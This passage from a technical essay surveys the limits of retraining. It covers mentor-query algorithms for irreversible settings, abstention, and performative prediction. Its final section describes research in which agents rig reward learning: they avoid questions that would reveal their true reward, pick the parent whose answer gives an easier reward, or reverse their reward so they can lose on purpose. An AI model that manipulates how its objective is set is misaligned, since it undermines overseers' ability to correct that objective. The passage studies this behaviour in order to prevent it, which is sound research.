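This isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks about a vanishing share of its decisions has a worst-case regret that tends to 1. Their construction splits the inputs between 0 and 1 into many short sections and chooses the safe action in each section independently. With 10,000 sections, a million decisions, 1,000 questions and $L = 1$, for example, the agent never asks about at least 90% of the sections, and it guesses wrong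 in about half of those. It makes about 450,000 wrong decisions, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per decision. Together they reduce its chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor is perfectly safe.

The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. A finite VC dimension is sufficient if the inputs are not too concentrated on any small set. The algorithm runs an ordinary online learner, but before taking the learner's proposed action, it checks whether the mentor gave the same action in answer to an earlier question within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current input. If not, it asks the mentor before acting. A wrong action that passes the check can therefore add at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. Retraining, by contrast, corrects a model after it has made the mistake.

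Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents whose actions affect later states, in environments that never reset. With $n$ input dimensions they set $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$. Up to constants and logarithms, the agent then makes $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ mistakes and asks

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

questions, and the total added risk is of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. For $n = 1$ and 100 million decisions, that is 100 mistakes that each add at most $0.0001L$ to the risk, for a total of $0.01L$, and a million questions, or one for every 100 decisions.

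In the extended setting, a wrong action can lead to a permanently worse state and so lose up to 1 in reward at every remaining step, as in behaviour cloning. The bound on lost reward is therefore about $T$ times the bound on added risk, so it is of the same order as the number of questions. Loss per decision still tends to zero. Lost reward is measured against a mentor who starts in the same state and follows their own path. Some older definitions compare the agent with the mentor only in the states the agent reaches. Under those definitions, an agent that has ruined everything counts as optimal, because its actions no longer make any difference.

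The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions $n$ grows. With ten dimensions and 100 million decisions, the formula implies that the agent asks for help on 43% of decisions, and reducing that to 1% would take $10^{44}$ decisions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are barely better than asking every time, and suggest that an initial dataset could improve them. They also note that the algorithm must measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Such a detector would be hard to build even for CoinRun, where a level with the coin moved looks almost the same as a training level but calls for different behaviour.

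### No one to ask

Without a mentor, an agent can have to choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. This is the two-world problem again, and retraining doesn't solve it because the agent can learn which action is which only by trying one, and that step is irreversible.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with a safe option. At each step the agent can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The policy is known to be beneficial at one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. When the agent abstains, it does not learn what reward it would have received by committing.

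The agent needs to be cautious, because always committing on the first step can lead to infinite expected regret if the inputs' average distance from the familiar input is infinite. But caution can't help if every input is far away. Suppose all inputs are at distance $T = 10{,}000$ and $L = 1$. In the good world, committing always gives a reward of 1, and in the bad world it always gives $-9{,}999$. An agent that never commits has a regret of 10,000 over the $T$ steps in the good world, and a single trial in the bad world adds nearly as much. If the inputs are at distance $T$ for every $T$, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret tends to zero.

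Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm whose average regret does tend to zero if the inputs instead come independently from one fixed distribution. The algorithm commits only within a trusted region, which surrounds the familiar input and grows with $T$, and only where earlier results don't show that committing is harmful. Like the guarantee with a mentor, this one is useful mainly in low dimensions.

### Models that change the data they are trained on

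Retraining can also fail to reach the best model when every mistake is reversible and every label correct. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and define its performative risk as its loss on that distribution:

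$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z; \theta)].$$

Repeated retraining collects data from $D(\theta_t)$ and picks the $\theta_{t+1}$ that minimises loss on those data. A model is stable if retraining returns the same model.

Retraining may never converge. Suppose a traffic app predicts the probability $\theta$ of a jam. If $\theta$ is at least 1/2, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear; otherwise they take it and there is a jam. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 1 and 0. Each prediction is wrong, so the squared loss is 1 in every round, however much data the developer collects. A constant prediction of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.25.

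Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper bound on how far the distribution moves per unit change in the parameters, measured by the average distance probability must move. Let $\gamma$ be the minimum curvature of the loss, and let $\beta$ be an upper bound on how fast its gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$ the models approach a single stable point. If any one of these conditions is dropped, retraining can fail to converge. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the framework so that the distribution depends on a model's predictions rather than its parameters, which suits networks better because different parameters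 can produce the same predictions.

The stable model need not be the best one. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature $x$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1 (a simplifying assumption that doesn't affect the result), the model predicts a probability of $1/2 + \theta x$ for some outcome, and the true probability is $1/2 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$. With squared loss,

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\theta^2,$$

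so the best value is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Retraining sets $\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$ and converges to $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$. The table uses $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted probability at $x = 1$ | True probability after deployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before any deployment | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 |
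| Best | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.17 |

More samples in each round bring the result closer to the stable model but do not reduce the gap of about 0.009 between the stable model and the best one. The stable model was trained on exactly the distribution it is deployed on, and no other model does better on that distribution, so this isn't a mismatch gap in the earlier sense. The gap exists because the best model does better on the different distribution that its own deployment would create.

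The best model in the table also predicts probabilities less accurately than the stable one. It overstates them because extreme predictions push people towards more predictable outcomes, which are easier to score well on. People therefore don't always want the model with the lower performative risk. If the bank could lower its loss by making doubtful borrowers certain to default, most people would prefer the stable model.

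When the loss is strongly convex and changes with the data at a rate of at most $L_z$, the distance between stable and best parameters is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, so they are close if the distribution responds only weakly to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that they can be far apart in other cases, and identifies conditions under which the performative risk is convex and a developer can minimise it directly. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) reviews several ways to do so, such as estimating how the distribution responds to the model or treating the choice of model as an exploration problem. These methods need information about what happens under different models, which more data collected under the current model can't provide on its own.

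The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) relates the problem to Stackelberg games, in which one player moves first and the other responds. When loan applicants adjust their finances to suit a bank's model, the bank does best to choose a model with their response in mind, but retraining only adjusts the model to their last response.

### Agents that can influence what they learn to want

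Ordinary retraining changes the data as a side effect, but reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour leads to more reward. If the agent is still learning its reward function, that can include behaviour that influences which function it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The answer fixes the child's reward function, and the banker's reward is much easier to earn. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

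A learning process is unriggable if the agent's behaviour cannot change the expected reward function. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent can reverse its reward before the toss, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The agent is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses its reward, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

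Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with two possible reward functions. Money was worth 10 under the banker reward function, a stethoscope was worth 1 under the doctor reward function, and each move carried a penalty of 0.1. A standard agent that asked neither parent gave the two functions equal weight. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct and compared the standard agent with a "counterfactual" one, which used the reward function the mother would have named if asked.

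| What the agent knows about the answers | What the standard agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent has all the information it needs and still avoids the question. It calculates its own reward as 4.9, because half the weight stays on the banker's reward until someone answers. Longer training would not correct this, since taking the money is the optimal policy for the process it was given.

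The counterfactual method can make any such process uninfluenceable. For example, a developer could tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from this about what the envelope would have contained. However, the developer has to define "asking", "writing" and much else rigorously in advance, which is difficult.

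Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Retraining in the low-stakes setting relies on people correcting the objective as new situations arise, so it requires that the system can do little to influence those corrections before the next round of training.
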